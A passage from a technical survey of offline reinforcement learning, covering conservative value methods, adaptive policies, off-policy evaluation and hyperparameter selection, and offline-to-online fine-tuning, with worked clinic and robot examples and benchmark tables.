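MCQ averaged 72.8 on 12 D4RL datasets of simulated walking and running by non-expert policies, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. IQL averaged 59.9, CQL 59.1 and TD3+BC 58.2. Lyu and colleagues tuned MCQ's weight on the logged data separately for each dataset. When they lowered it to 0.5 or 0.3, the value estimates collapsed and performance fell significantly, so even a mild penalty does harm if it dominates training.

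### Changing course during an episode

All these methods fix the policy before deployment. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) argues that the policy should instead adapt to what it encounters. One of its examples is a driver whose records cover the main roads well and the side streets poorly.

Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes. A side street takes 10 minutes if it is clear and 60 if it is blocked, both equally likely. Always taking the side street averages 35 minutes, so the main road is the better fixed policy. But if the driver can see after five minutes whether the street is blocked and turn back, the blocked case takes 5 + 5 + 30 = 40 minutes. The average is then 25 minutes, better than either fixed policy.

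The adaptive driver is still ten minutes late when the street is blocked. Requiring the new policy to perform at least as well as the old one in every plausible environment would therefore rule out this plan. Ghosh and colleagues instead maximize average performance over the environments that fit the data, even if the new policy does worse than the old one in some of them.

In the second example, a room has four doors, and a picture indicates which one is unlocked. A learner that can't read a new picture well might assign the doors probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A fixed policy that always tries the most likely door gets out 40% of the time and otherwise pulls at the same locked door forever. More caution doesn't help, because the policy has no safer door to choose. A policy that remembers which doors were locked always gets out within four tries, and takes two on average. Choosing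 a door at random each time would also work eventually, but even with the best probabilities it would take about 3.8 tries on average.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best fixed policy can do far worse than the best adaptive one. Their algorithm, APE-V, trains several value networks, each representing one hypothesis about the environment. It weights them equally at first, then shifts weight during the episode toward those whose values best match what happens. The policy learns in advance how to act under every weighting.

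The researchers tested APE-V on computer-generated mazes, using logs that covered every location in the training mazes. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new ones, compared with 75% for a cautious policy using the same kind of ensemble. With four training runs and a standard deviation of about four points, that difference is only weak evidence that APE-V is better. The gap was wider with 200 training mazes, at 31% to 23%. The gains on D4RL were minor, which the researchers attribute to its logs rarely leaving several distinct strategies to choose from.

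### Learning without a penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, remove the penalty on model disagreement. Their first example has two slot machines and a log that covers only the first, which pays out half the time. An ensemble of models disagrees about ten times as much about the second machine, so a large penalty makes the policy play the first forever. Without the penalty, a policy with memory tries the second machine and then keeps playing the better one. If it spends ten of 100 plays on this trial and then chooses correctly, it gets about three fewer payouts than it would by always playing the first machine if the second pays 20% of the time, and about 30 more if the second pays 80%. In a clinic, the same trial would mean giving ten patients a treatment that the log doesn't cover.

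Their full method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment and has the policy practice in one at a time. The policy isn't told which model it is in and has to adapt to what happens. The main danger without a penalty is overestimation, which NEUBAY reduces with long simulations. After H simulated steps, the value target is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \hat r_j + \gamma^H Q$$

With γ = 0.99, discounting leaves 95% of the effect of an overestimated Q-value after five steps but only 13% after 200. Each simulation stops when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the logged data, and this stopping rule is a form of caution.

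The researchers then put the penalty back at various strengths, keeping the rest of the method the same. They also tried a version without memory.

| Logs | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | No penalty, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL walking and running, narrower data (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
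| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| Maze navigation (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

Strong penalties lowered every average score. But memory made little difference in walking and running tasks, so most of NEUBAY's success there must come from something other than adaptation. Caution also helped a lot in some cases, which the averages don't show. On one Hopper log, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, and on another from 24.5 to 48.2. On the second log, the standard deviation across six runs without a penalty was 28.5, larger than the mean. That spread would matter to a hospital that trains only one policy, because a single run could score far from the mean.

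Across the 33 logs, the benefit depended on the data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 logs from poor policies, 5 of 7 from middling policies with moderately varied behavior, and 3 of 15 narrow logs from middling or good policies. Its average was below the best cautious competitor's on every benchmark, by 3.5 points on D4RL's walking and running tasks and by 36 on maze navigation. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each log by testing in the true environment, which they say is common practice.

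Less caution improves performance when the old policy is poor and the log contains enough alternatives for a model to evaluate them. It also helps if the new policy can detect and correct its mistakes while in use. Ni and colleagues recommend their method for such data and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical. A user can see from the log how well the old policy did, but not how much better another policy could do.

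Lyu and colleagues' results also show that the effect of caution depends on the data. On random data from a simulated running robot, SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm without offline safeguards, scored 29.7, while the offline methods CQL and IQL scored 17.5 and 13.1. On data from a half-trained policy for Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, SAC scored 0.8 and CQL scored 53.0.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that if a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should preserve its ability to improve. An action whose probability falls almost to zero is hard to recover later, even if experience would show that it works. They accept that some caution may still be necessary and that relaxing it brings back overestimation. They also note that benchmarks rarely test whether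 a policy improves with use, and propose scoring policies over several consecutive episodes.

### Good values, poorly used

Some of the performance loss has little to do with caution. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) separately varied how the learner estimates values and how it turns them into a policy, and found that the latter often mattered more. Methods that only reweight logged actions made poor use of their learned values. Switching to a method that trains the policy to favor higher-value actions while staying near the data often improved performance substantially.

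In the clinic example with α = 10, IQL's reweighting gives C to only 15% of patients. By IQL's own estimates, the resulting policy succeeds 66% of the time, compared with 90% for C. Better value estimates would not remove that gap. Here the gap is also useful protection, because the estimate for C is based on ten patients.

Park, Frans and colleagues also found that policies often failed in states outside the training data, even when they did well in familiar ones. Logs with broader coverage helped, even if the logged behavior was worse. So a low score doesn't by itself mean a method was too pessimistic.

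### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Caution can also make a learner robust to mistakes in the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in benchmark logs with zeros or the negatives of the true rewards. On many logs, offline methods still learned policies that performed well and behaved safely.

They trace this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. Pessimism favors actions that keep the learner within the data for a long time. Suppose a walking robot's records stop whenever it falls. Even if every reward is zero, a pessimistic robot learns to keep walking, because a fall leads to states with no data.

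In the clinic, reversing the rewards would make the naive learner choose A, the treatment with the lowest success rate. The clinic would lose only about one recovery per 100 patients compared with the baseline, because its doctors never gave anyone a terrible treatment. If the clinic also stocked a poison that nobody had received, a network might predict a high reversed reward for it, but pessimism would keep the learner from choosing it.

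Li, Misra and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a pessimistic learner finds a nearly optimal and safe policy from any reward in a given class. This is reassuring for designers who can't specify a reward exactly but can control what enters the log. But if the log contains plenty of harmful behavior, staying within it doesn't prevent harm, and a wrong reward may favor that behavior.

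The same effect makes benchmark scores hard to interpret. If a method scores 90 with the true rewards and 85 with every reward set to zero, most of its score comes from the choice of data. Researchers can detect this by repeating the test with wrong rewards, but not by comparing scores under the true rewards alone.

### Offline learning against plain imitation

Imitation ignores rewards, so it shows how much the logged actions alone can achieve. Lyu and colleagues included it in their tests. Averaging their results over three simulated robots gives:

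| Source of the log | Imitation | CQL | IQL | MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 2.4 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 25.8 |
| Training history of a half-trained policy | 24.8 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 83.2 |
| Half-trained policy | 56.1 | 57.8 | 64.0 | 77.9 |
| Half-trained and expert policies mixed | 62.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 104.3 |
| Expert policy | 102.1 | 100.4 | 104.8 | 104.9 |

Offline RL improves on imitation most when the logs are of mixed quality, because the learner can use rewards to tell which behavior to copy. On expert logs, imitation does about as well as offline RL. CQL also barely beats imitation on logs from a single half-trained policy, which contain few examples of better behavior.

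Theoretical results are similar. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) shows that offline learning can beat imitation even with expert data in some environments, such as those with sparse rewards. It also shows that learning offline from enough noisy data can beat imitating an expert, especially in long tasks. Suppose a task has two critical decisions and the logged workers get each right 90% of the time. Perfect imitation succeeds in 81% of episodes, while a learner that can tell which choices led to failure could succeed every time. In this example, the rewards would not help if the log contained only correct choices.

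The comparison also depends on how much testing each method gets. Jackson and colleagues cite a study by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who measured how each algorithm's performance changed with the number of online evaluations allowed for tuning. They concluded that imitation outperformed all the offline methods they compared. MCQ's scores in the table rely on a setting chosen separately for each log, so a hospital that can't try several policies on patients may not see the same advantage over imitation.

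## Choosing a policy and its settings without deploying it

Every method described so far has settings that the user must choose, and these can matter as much as the method. In the three-treatment example, SPIBB's threshold alone determined whether patients mostly received B, all received C or stayed on the old policy. Researchers usually try many settings, run the resulting policies in a simulator and report the best score. A clinic with only its records can't test policies this way. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) calls this reliance on simulators a considerable barrier to practical use.

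### Scoring policies from the log

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard alternative. The user trains many policies with different settings, scores each one using the logged data, and deploys the top-scoring policy or the top few. In their tests, the best score was each policy's expected return as estimated by *fitted Q evaluation* (FQE).

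FQE takes a fixed policy π and estimates its Q-values by repeated regression. It starts with an estimate of zero everywhere. Round k then fits a new function to the logged steps:

$$\hat Q_k = \arg\min_Q \sum_i \Big( Q(s_i,a_i) - r_i - \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s'_i)\,\hat Q_{k-1}(s'_i,a') \Big)^2$$

The first round estimates the immediate rewards, the second adds the rewards one step later, and so on. The policy's score is the final estimate averaged over the starting states in the log, using the actions π would take there.

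FQE averages over the policy's actions, whereas Q-learning takes the maximum, so FQE doesn't itself select overestimated actions. But the policy may already choose them, and FQE doesn't penalize estimates based on little data. In the clinic, it would therefore rank "always C" first, as the naive learner did.

FQE has its own settings, including network size, learning rate and training length. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, call choosing them a chicken-and-egg problem and report that FQE often diverges on policies trained with CQL. Paine and colleagues used the default settings from existing code for another algorithm and left open how to choose better ones. *HOPE* (2023) reports FQE results for whichever of four convergence thresholds came closest to the true values or ranked the policies best. A clinic would not know the true values, so it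 could not check which threshold was best. Miyaguchi (2022), in *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*, proposes four ways to choose the settings from data, which differ in computing time and in how well they tolerate distribution shift.

### How well the scores work

Fu, Kumar and colleagues judged in *D4RL* (2020) that off-policy evaluation was not yet reliable enough to score benchmark entries. They cited a 2017 advertising competition that had used it with a dataset of unprecedented size. The estimates varied so much that the top entries were not statistically distinguishable from the baseline.

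*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, using 10,000 test episodes to find each policy's true return. No estimator was consistently best. FQE came within 10% of the best performer 23.7% of the time, and a hybrid that combines FQE with importance weights did so 30% of the time. The best estimator based on importance weights alone managed 4.7%. FQE did best when data were limited, while the hybrids were much better when the recorded state left out relevant information. These figures measure errors in estimated returns, so they don't show directly how well an estimator ranks policies.

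Paine and colleagues tested how well the scores rank policies. For each of several simulated robot tasks, they trained 256 policies with three algorithms: plain imitation; CRR, a cautious method that imitates the better logged actions; and D4PG, which has no offline safeguards. They compared the scores with the policies' actual returns over 100 episodes, using two measures. *Rank correlation* is 1 when the scores put the policies in the right order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. *Regret@5* is the gap in return between the best policy overall and the best of the five highest-scoring policies.

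The value estimates each algorithm learned during training were too high on every task. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies appeared the best but were actually the worst. Re-evaluating the policies with FQE reduced the overestimation but didn't remove it. For imitation and CRR, the rank correlation between FQE scores and actual returns was above 0.9 on most tasks, and regret@5 was often close to zero. On the humanoid tasks, the correlation remained low for D4PG and for all the policies ranked together.

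So caution also makes policies easier to rank, by keeping them close to the logged behavior. But regret@5 assumes that the user can try five policies in the real environment, and a clinic may be able to deploy only one. Paine and colleagues also didn't investigate how much data reliable ranking requires. Both measures concern average returns, but Yang, Dai and colleagues suggest in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) that safety-critical users could instead rank policies by their worst outcomes.

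Fu, Norouzi and colleagues released a larger benchmark, DeepOPE, in 2021. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021) takes its comparison results from DeepOPE and uses the same two kinds of ranking measure. Errors in estimated returns on DeepOPE can still be large. In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026), van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus ran FQE with 60 different settings on each of 220 combinations of environment, log and policy. Even after they used the log to choose among the 60 estimates, the average error was about 0.6 times the gap between the best and worst policies' returns.

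### When selection is easier than evaluation

Large errors don't necessarily ruin a ranking. An estimator that overstates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points still puts the policies in the right order. A wrong choice between two nearly equal policies also costs little. Suppose the estimated difference between two policies has a standard error of 10 points:

| True difference | Chance of picking the worse policy | Average loss |
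|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 46% | 0.5 points |
| 7.5 points | 23% | 1.7 points |
| 30 points | 0.1% | 0.04 points |

Moderate differences are the most harmful, because they are easy to miss but still large enough to matter. Liu and colleagues similarly found that, when selecting among simulators to evaluate a policy, the error was largest when the simulators differed moderately and smaller when they were nearly alike or very different.

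In the worst case, however, selection needs about as much data as evaluation, because a reliable selector can be used to evaluate. To measure a policy's success rate, the clinic could use the selector to compare that policy with an imaginary treatment that works 50% of the time. If the policy wins, the next imaginary treatment works 75% of the time, and if it loses, 25%. Ten comparisons, each halving the remaining range, would narrow the rate to about a tenth of a percentage point if the selector made no mistakes. Selection can therefore be much easier only when the candidates have something helpful in common, such as making the same decision for most patients.

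### Why the winner's score is too high

Picking the policy with the highest of many noisy scores favors policies whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose twenty settings produce twenty different policies that would each cure 60% of patients, slightly below the baseline's 61.2%. If the clinic's estimates of these rates have independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error of 5 points each, the highest estimate will be about 69% on average. A clinic that deployed the policy with that estimate would expect a cure rate about eight points above the baseline's, but the actual rate would be about one point below it.

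An ordinary 95% lower bound, which lies 8.2 points below the estimate, doesn't solve this. For any one policy, the bound is above the true rate 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the twenty bounds is too high is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Since all twenty policies have the same true rate, the winner's bound is too high whenever any of them is.

The standard correction for K candidates allows each bound an error probability of δ/K. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most K × δ/K = δ, even if the errors are related. With twenty candidates and δ = 0.05, each bound has an error probability of 0.25% and lies 14 points below its estimate. Reducing that margin back to 8.2 points would take 2.9 times as many records. With 256 candidates, as in Paine and colleagues' tests, it would take about 4.6 times as many.

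Alternatively, the clinic can choose a policy using half the records and test only that policy on the other half, much as High-Confidence Policy Improvement does. The test can then use the full 5%, and with half the data its margin is 11.6 points, which is smaller than 14 points. Under these assumptions, splitting gives the smaller margin whenever there are more than five candidates. However, the choice of policy is also based on only half the data.

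A single split can also mislead by chance. Nine of the ten patients on C recovered, so with five of them in each half, C's success rate in the half used for scoring is either 0.8 or 1.0, depending on which half contains the one failure. Repeating the split many times and averaging the scores gives 0.9 again. This removes the luck of the split, but every split reuses the same ten patients, so fifty splits are not fifty independent tests. Repeated splits are most useful for choosing settings. The user then usually retrains with the best settings on all the data, which produces a new policy that nobody has tested. Certifying that policy requires records that were not used in the training or the choice.

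### Tournaments between value functions

Suppose the clinic evaluates one policy using FQE with fifteen different settings and gets fifteen Q-functions that disagree. It could check how well each satisfies the Bellman equation on held-out records. For a logged step from s to s′, the gap is

$$g_i = Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma\,Q_i(s',\pi)$$

where Q_i(s′,π) is the average value of the policy's actions in s′. The obvious test picks the function with the smallest average squared gap, but this can favor the wrong function when outcomes are random.

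For example, suppose half of referred patients go to a doctor whose treatment always works and half to one whose treatment never works. Ignoring the discount, the correct values are 0.5 for a referral and 1 and 0 for the two doctors. The correct function has a gap of 0.5 on every referral record, because each patient sees only one of the doctors, and no gap on the treatment records. With equal numbers of both kinds of record, its average squared gap is 0.125. A wrong function that also values a referral at 0.5 but values the doctors at 0.75 and 0.25 has a squared gap of 0.0625 on every record, so its average is lower than the correct function's.

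Tournament methods avoid this by not squaring the gap. For the correct function, the gap averages zero for every state and action, and multiplying it by any fixed function of the state and action keeps the average at zero. BVFT, an early tournament method, groups states and actions by the candidates' values and then compares the candidates in pairs. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Jiang, 2021) applied it to choosing policies. Halving BVFT's guaranteed error takes 16 times as much data, instead of the usual four times.

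Liu and colleagues' method, LSTD-Tournament, achieves the usual rate. Its inputs are the policy, m candidate Q-functions and n held-out steps. It multiplies each candidate's gap by the values of every candidate in turn, and picks the candidate whose largest average is closest to zero:

$$\hat\imath = \arg\min_i \max_k \Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} Q_k(s_t,a_t)\,g_{i,t}\Big|$$

In the two-doctor example, with enough records, the correct function scores 0 and the wrong one 0.0625, so the correct one wins. If the correct function is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1−δ the selected function's estimate of the policy's return is off by at most

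$$\max_{i \ne i^*} \frac{24\,V_{\max}^3}{\sigma_i}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(8m/\delta)}{n}}$$

where i* is the correct candidate. The quantity σ_i measures how well the data distinguish candidate i from the correct one, and it can be close to zero if their values are nearly proportional. The number of candidates appears inside the logarithm because of the same δ/K correction. The bound is very loose. With returns between 0 and 1, 15 candidates, 3,200 steps, δ = 0.05 and σ_i as large as 1, it is 1.18.

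Liu and colleagues tested LSTD-Tournament on Hopper with 15 candidate simulators that differed in gravity or random noise. It was reliable throughout, while methods that sometimes beat it failed badly when the true environment changed. BVFT mostly gave the same results as the squared gap. These experiments are preliminary and use a single robot task.

Van der Laan and colleagues' method multiplies the gap by the difference between two candidates, h_ij = Q_i − Q_j, instead of by a candidate's own values. If Q_j is close to the truth, this difference is close to Q_i's error, so the product is large when Q_i is wrong. A very bad rival could inflate the score of a good candidate, so the method subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the difference. Each candidate's score is its worst result against any rival:

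$$\max_j \left\{ \Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_t h_{ij}(s_t,a_t)\,g_{i,t}\Big| - \frac14\Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_t h_{ij}(s_t,a_t)\big[h_{ij}(s_t,a_t)-\gamma h_{ij}(s'_t,\pi)\big]\Big| \right\}$$

The candidate with the lowest score wins. The correct function need not be among the candidates. For K candidates and independent records, the winner's typical error on the logged states and actions is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most

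$$e^* + \frac{2}{\kappa}\,b^* + \frac{C}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(12K/\delta)}{n}}$$

where e* is the best candidate's error, b* is the amount by which that candidate violates the Bellman equation, and C is a constant. The number κ depends on how the policy's behavior relates to the log. If the policy produced the log, κ is at least 1−γ, which for γ = 0.99 allows the second term to reach 200 times b*. Under distribution shift, there may be no positive κ, and the guarantee then fails. A second version removes this condition by using marginalized importance weights, which the user must first estimate.

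The table gives the average error in estimated return, in the task's own units, on Liu and colleagues' Hopper tests with 3,200 held-out steps. "Poor coverage" means the logs contain little of what the evaluated policies would do.

| Selection method | Main tests | Poor coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman tournament | 1.78 | 5.26 |
| Bellman tournament, weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 |
| LSTD-Tournament, best version | 2.46 | 6.50 |
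| Squared gap | 6.75 | 12.02 |

On DeepOPE, the tournament methods were almost tied, with errors between 0.59 and 0.60 of the range of returns, compared with 0.73 for the squared gap. A tournament can only pick the best of the available estimates, and all of them may be poor. Each tournament also covers only one policy, so a user choosing among policies has to run one for each and compare the winning estimates. This brings back the bias toward policies whose values are overestimated by chance.

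### Tuning everything offline

In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) try to remove online tests from the whole process. Their first method, SOReL, uses the log to train an ensemble of models, each representing one plausible environment. It then trains a policy with memory to do well on average across them, much as NEUBAY does. The median return across the models is the forecast of how the policy will perform once deployed, and the spread of returns indicates how far to trust that forecast.

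SOReL tunes its model settings using the *posterior information loss*, an estimate from the log of how far the models' predictions are from the true environment. It tunes its policy-training settings using the forecast return. Fellows and colleagues prove that the information loss limits how far the policy can fall short of the best one, and that under standard regularity conditions this shortfall shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of logged steps. A second method, TOReL, uses similar signals to tune other algorithms, such as IQL and ReBRAC.

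On standard simulated robot tasks, SOReL's average forecast error was less than a quarter of FQE's. The true returns fell within the predicted range once the information loss was calibrated. TOReL matched or beat tuning based on off-policy evaluation, and roughly matched or beat a method that tests policies in the environment. These results are promising, but SOReL's forecast can still be wrong if the models in its ensemble share a mistake.

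Some applied work chooses settings from logs alone. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) used less than half a month of location records from a bus route in Chengdu, China, to train a policy that briefly holds buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced. They chose its settings using the value estimates learned during training, the kind of score that Paine and colleagues found less reliable than FQE. In numerical experiments based on the route's data, the policy did about as well as one carefully tuned through online learning, and sometimes better.

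### Counting the trials

If users do test policies before deployment, a fair comparison has to count the tests. Jackson and colleagues distinguish four situations: deploying a single policy untested, choosing among several in trials before deployment, choosing among them after deployment, and continuing to train one policy on new data. They argue that many published results implicitly belong to the second situation, with no limit on the number of trials. Their protocol sets a limit:

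1. Fix the range of settings for each method, and keep it the same for every log.
2. Train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from that range, and record each policy's returns over many episodes.
3. Draw eight of the policies and simulate a user who tries one policy at a time, seeing the return of a single episode. A standard rule balances trying promising policies with trying those tested least.
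4. After each trial, record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. Repeat the simulation 500 times with different draws.

The result is a curve showing how good the chosen policy is after any number of trials. Traditional benchmark scores correspond to the far end of the curve, where trials are unlimited. The rankings given earlier, in which ReBRAC and IQL led but no method did well on all nine logs, come from these curves. Jackson and colleagues then combined ReBRAC with IQL's weighting of logged actions. The combination beat ReBRAC at every trial budget on six of the nine logs and IQL on seven, even though the simulated user had a wider range of settings to search.

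Trying more policies sometimes made the choice worse. On one Hopper log, some of ReBRAC's policies had a lower average return than others but a higher best episode. Suppose one policy always scores 80, and seven others each score 100 in 40% of episodes and 20 in the rest, for an average of 52. If the user tries the steady policy and one of the others once each, the worse policy looks better 40% of the time. If the user tries all eight once each, at least one of the seven scores 100 about 97% of the time, and the user picks it. The user can correct the mistake only by trying the same policies repeatedly, and in a clinic each trial would involve a patient.

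## Continuing to learn after deployment

In the three-treatment example, more training on the old records can't settle how good C is, but treating new patients with C can. Developers therefore often deploy an offline policy and keep training it on the results, which is called *fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning can also repair errors that come from learning passively, as it did in the Atari experiments by Ostrovski and colleagues.

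### Why performance drops first

Fine-tuning often makes a policy worse before improving it. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned policies from four offline methods on a simulated robot pick-and-place task. All four started at about half the maximum score. IQL, TD3+BC and an older method then improved slowly, but conservative Q-learning (CQL) lost much of what it had learned and needed a lot of new experience to return to its starting score.

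This happened because CQL's value estimates were far too low. Suppose treatment B works 70% of the time, but cautious training has pushed its estimate down to 0.2. During fine-tuning, the clinic tries a fourth treatment that works 40% of the time. The new results bring its estimate to about 0.4, twice B's, so the learner switches patients to it. The learner returns them to B only after more data have raised B's estimate too.

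The low estimates did no harm offline, because the estimates for untested actions were even lower and the learner only had to rank the actions correctly. New data correct some estimates before others, which upsets the ranking. In the robot task, CQL's average estimate jumped when fine-tuning began, and its success rate recovered as the estimates reached the right scale.

### A floor under the estimates

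Nakamoto and colleagues' method, Cal-QL (calibrated Q-learning), stops lowering an estimate once it reaches the value of a reference policy μ, for which they use the behavior policy. CQL's penalty is the average value of the policy's actions minus the average value of the logged actions. Cal-QL changes the first term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^\mu(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

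When Q(s,a) is below V^μ(s), the maximum no longer depends on Q, so the penalty stops pushing Q down. In the clinic, the floor would be the baseline's value of 0.612, so the fourth treatment, at 0.4, would not look better than B. A treatment that works 65% of the time still could look better, but switching to it would lose five recoveries per 100 patients, compared with 30 for the fourth treatment. With neural networks, the floor holds only approximately.

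For V^μ(s), the researchers mostly use the return that the logged episode earned from state s onward. This estimate is noisy when outcomes depend on luck. A patient's return is 0 or 1, so the penalty would stop for patients who recovered and continue for those who didn't. A network that predicts the average return avoids this noise, and in a simulated kitchen it worked about as well as the logged returns.

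The analysis in the paper splits the total loss during fine-tuning, compared with the best policy, into two parts:

$$\sum_k \Big[V^*(s_0) - \max_a Q_k(s_0,a)\Big] + \sum_k \Big[\max_a Q_k(s_0,a) - V^{\pi_k}(s_0)\Big]$$

Here Q_k and π_k are the estimates and the policy in round k. Estimates that are too low increase the first sum, and estimates that are too high increase the second. Pessimism limits the second sum. Calibration limits the first sum to the gap between the best policy and the reference policy in each round, so calibration helps most when the reference policy is good.

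The main tests covered 11 simulated tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a robot hand. The table gives average scores out of 100. Regret is the average shortfall during fine-tuning, where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, with the penalty removed for fine-tuning | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
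| SAC with the old data, no offline training | – | 23 | 0.86 |

Cal-QL had the best final score on nine of the 11 tasks. In the pen-turning task, its score rose from 79 to 99, while CQL's fell from 55 to 13. Removing CQL's penalty when fine-tuning starts did more harm than leaving it in.

How much Cal-QL improves on CQL depends on the log. When the log came from a scripted controller that always followed the same route through a maze, CQL's performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL's didn't drop. With a varied log, CQL's value estimates were already above the floor that Cal-QL sets, and the two methods performed about the same.

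### Keeping the old data or discarding it

During fine-tuning, Cal-QL draws half of each training batch from the old log and half from new experience. If the clinic had 1,000 old records and 100 new ones, training would use each new record ten times as often as each old one. RLPD uses the same mix but starts without a pretrained policy. Warm-Start RL (WSRL) lets the pretrained policy collect some new data before any updates, then trains without the old log.

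WSRL clearly beats RLPD on one maze task but does clearly worse on a task where a robot hand moves a ball. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) explains this by comparing the pretrained policy's return with the average return in the log. The paper predicts that fine-tuning should stay close to the policy if the policy's return is higher, and keep using the log if the log's return is higher. If the two are similar, the choice should matter little.

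They tested this prediction in 63 settings, combining each of 21 logs with each of three pretraining methods, and did ten runs per setting. In every setting, they compared the best method that preserves the policy with the best one that preserves the log.

| Result | Policy better than log | Similar | Log better than policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving the policy worked better | **24** | 2 | 1 |
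| No clear difference | 6 | **2** | 3 |
| Preserving the log worked better | 2 | 4 | **19** |

The predictions were right in 45 of 63 settings (71%) and the opposite of the actual result in three. Always predicting that preserving the policy works better would have been right in 27. The rule did poorly when the policy and the log were similar, although most of the differences in those settings were small.

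Stronger safeguards against an early drop in performance also slowed later improvement. In 27 of the 32 settings where the policy was better than the logged data, collecting new data before updating worked better than keeping the offline method's penalty. In 13 of the 23 settings where the logged data was better, replaying it to a completely reset network worked better than replaying it to the pretrained one. A clinic that reset its network would treat its first new patients with an untrained policy.

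The rule is also hard to apply before deployment because the policy's return is still unknown. When Li, Ni and colleagues classified the settings using learned Q-values instead of the return, only 51% of the predictions were correct and 30% were the opposite of the truth.

### Later studies of fine-tuning

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (Su, Luo and Zhang, 2025) found that fine-tuning often lowered performance. The learner started with no log, so it first practiced with SAC, then used its own history as a log for offline training with IQL, and then fine-tuned the result for 400,000 to 450,000 steps. Across 12 tasks and two ways of preparing the log, fine-tuning with IQL lowered average performance in at least 21 of the 24 combinations. On the Hopper robot, performance fell sharply, then recovered, and exceeded its starting level by the end of a longer,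 million-step run. Earlier studies with better results had fine-tuned for about that many steps.

Fine-tuning with Cal-QL raised performance in 12 of the 24 combinations. But its offline policies were often much weaker than IQL's, and in every task the best final policy came from a method that started with IQL. The reward definition also mattered. In one kitchen task, Su and colleagues rewarded the robot only at the moment it completed a subtask, and fine-tuning cut Cal-QL's scores on the two logs by 64% and 82%. In the original Cal-QL tests, the reward at every step was the number of subtasks completed so far. With that reward, one loss shrank to 42% and the other became a 10% gain, which was well within the variation between runs.

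If the inherited value estimates cause the trouble, a developer could discard them. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first trains only an imitation policy on the log, then briefly trains a new value network on the log before fine-tuning. Across eight groups of simulated tasks, this matched or beat the usual approach for most of the four methods tested. On a puzzle task, flow Q-learning succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with less than 40% when it kept its old value network. However, an imitation policy makes little use of the rewards in the log, so most of the improvement has to come after deployment.

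The right amount of caution also depends on whether the environment has changed since the data were collected. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares four policies with different degrees of pessimism. The most pessimistic did best when the task was the same as in the logged data, and the most optimistic did best when the task's rewards and dynamics had changed. The proposed method, HiP3, therefore keeps a pool of policies and learns during deployment which one to use in each state. It had the highest average performance on both unchanged and changed tasks in the paper's D4RL tests.

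*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) presents a method for choosing which policy to train during online fine-tuning. In the paper's experiments, the same algorithm and settings could improve performance in one run and worsen it in another. The method fits a straight line to each policy's recent results to forecast its future performance, then fine-tunes whichever policy currently has the highest upper confidence bound on that forecast. On simulated control tasks, this outperformed both committing to one policy and dividing the trials equally among the policies.

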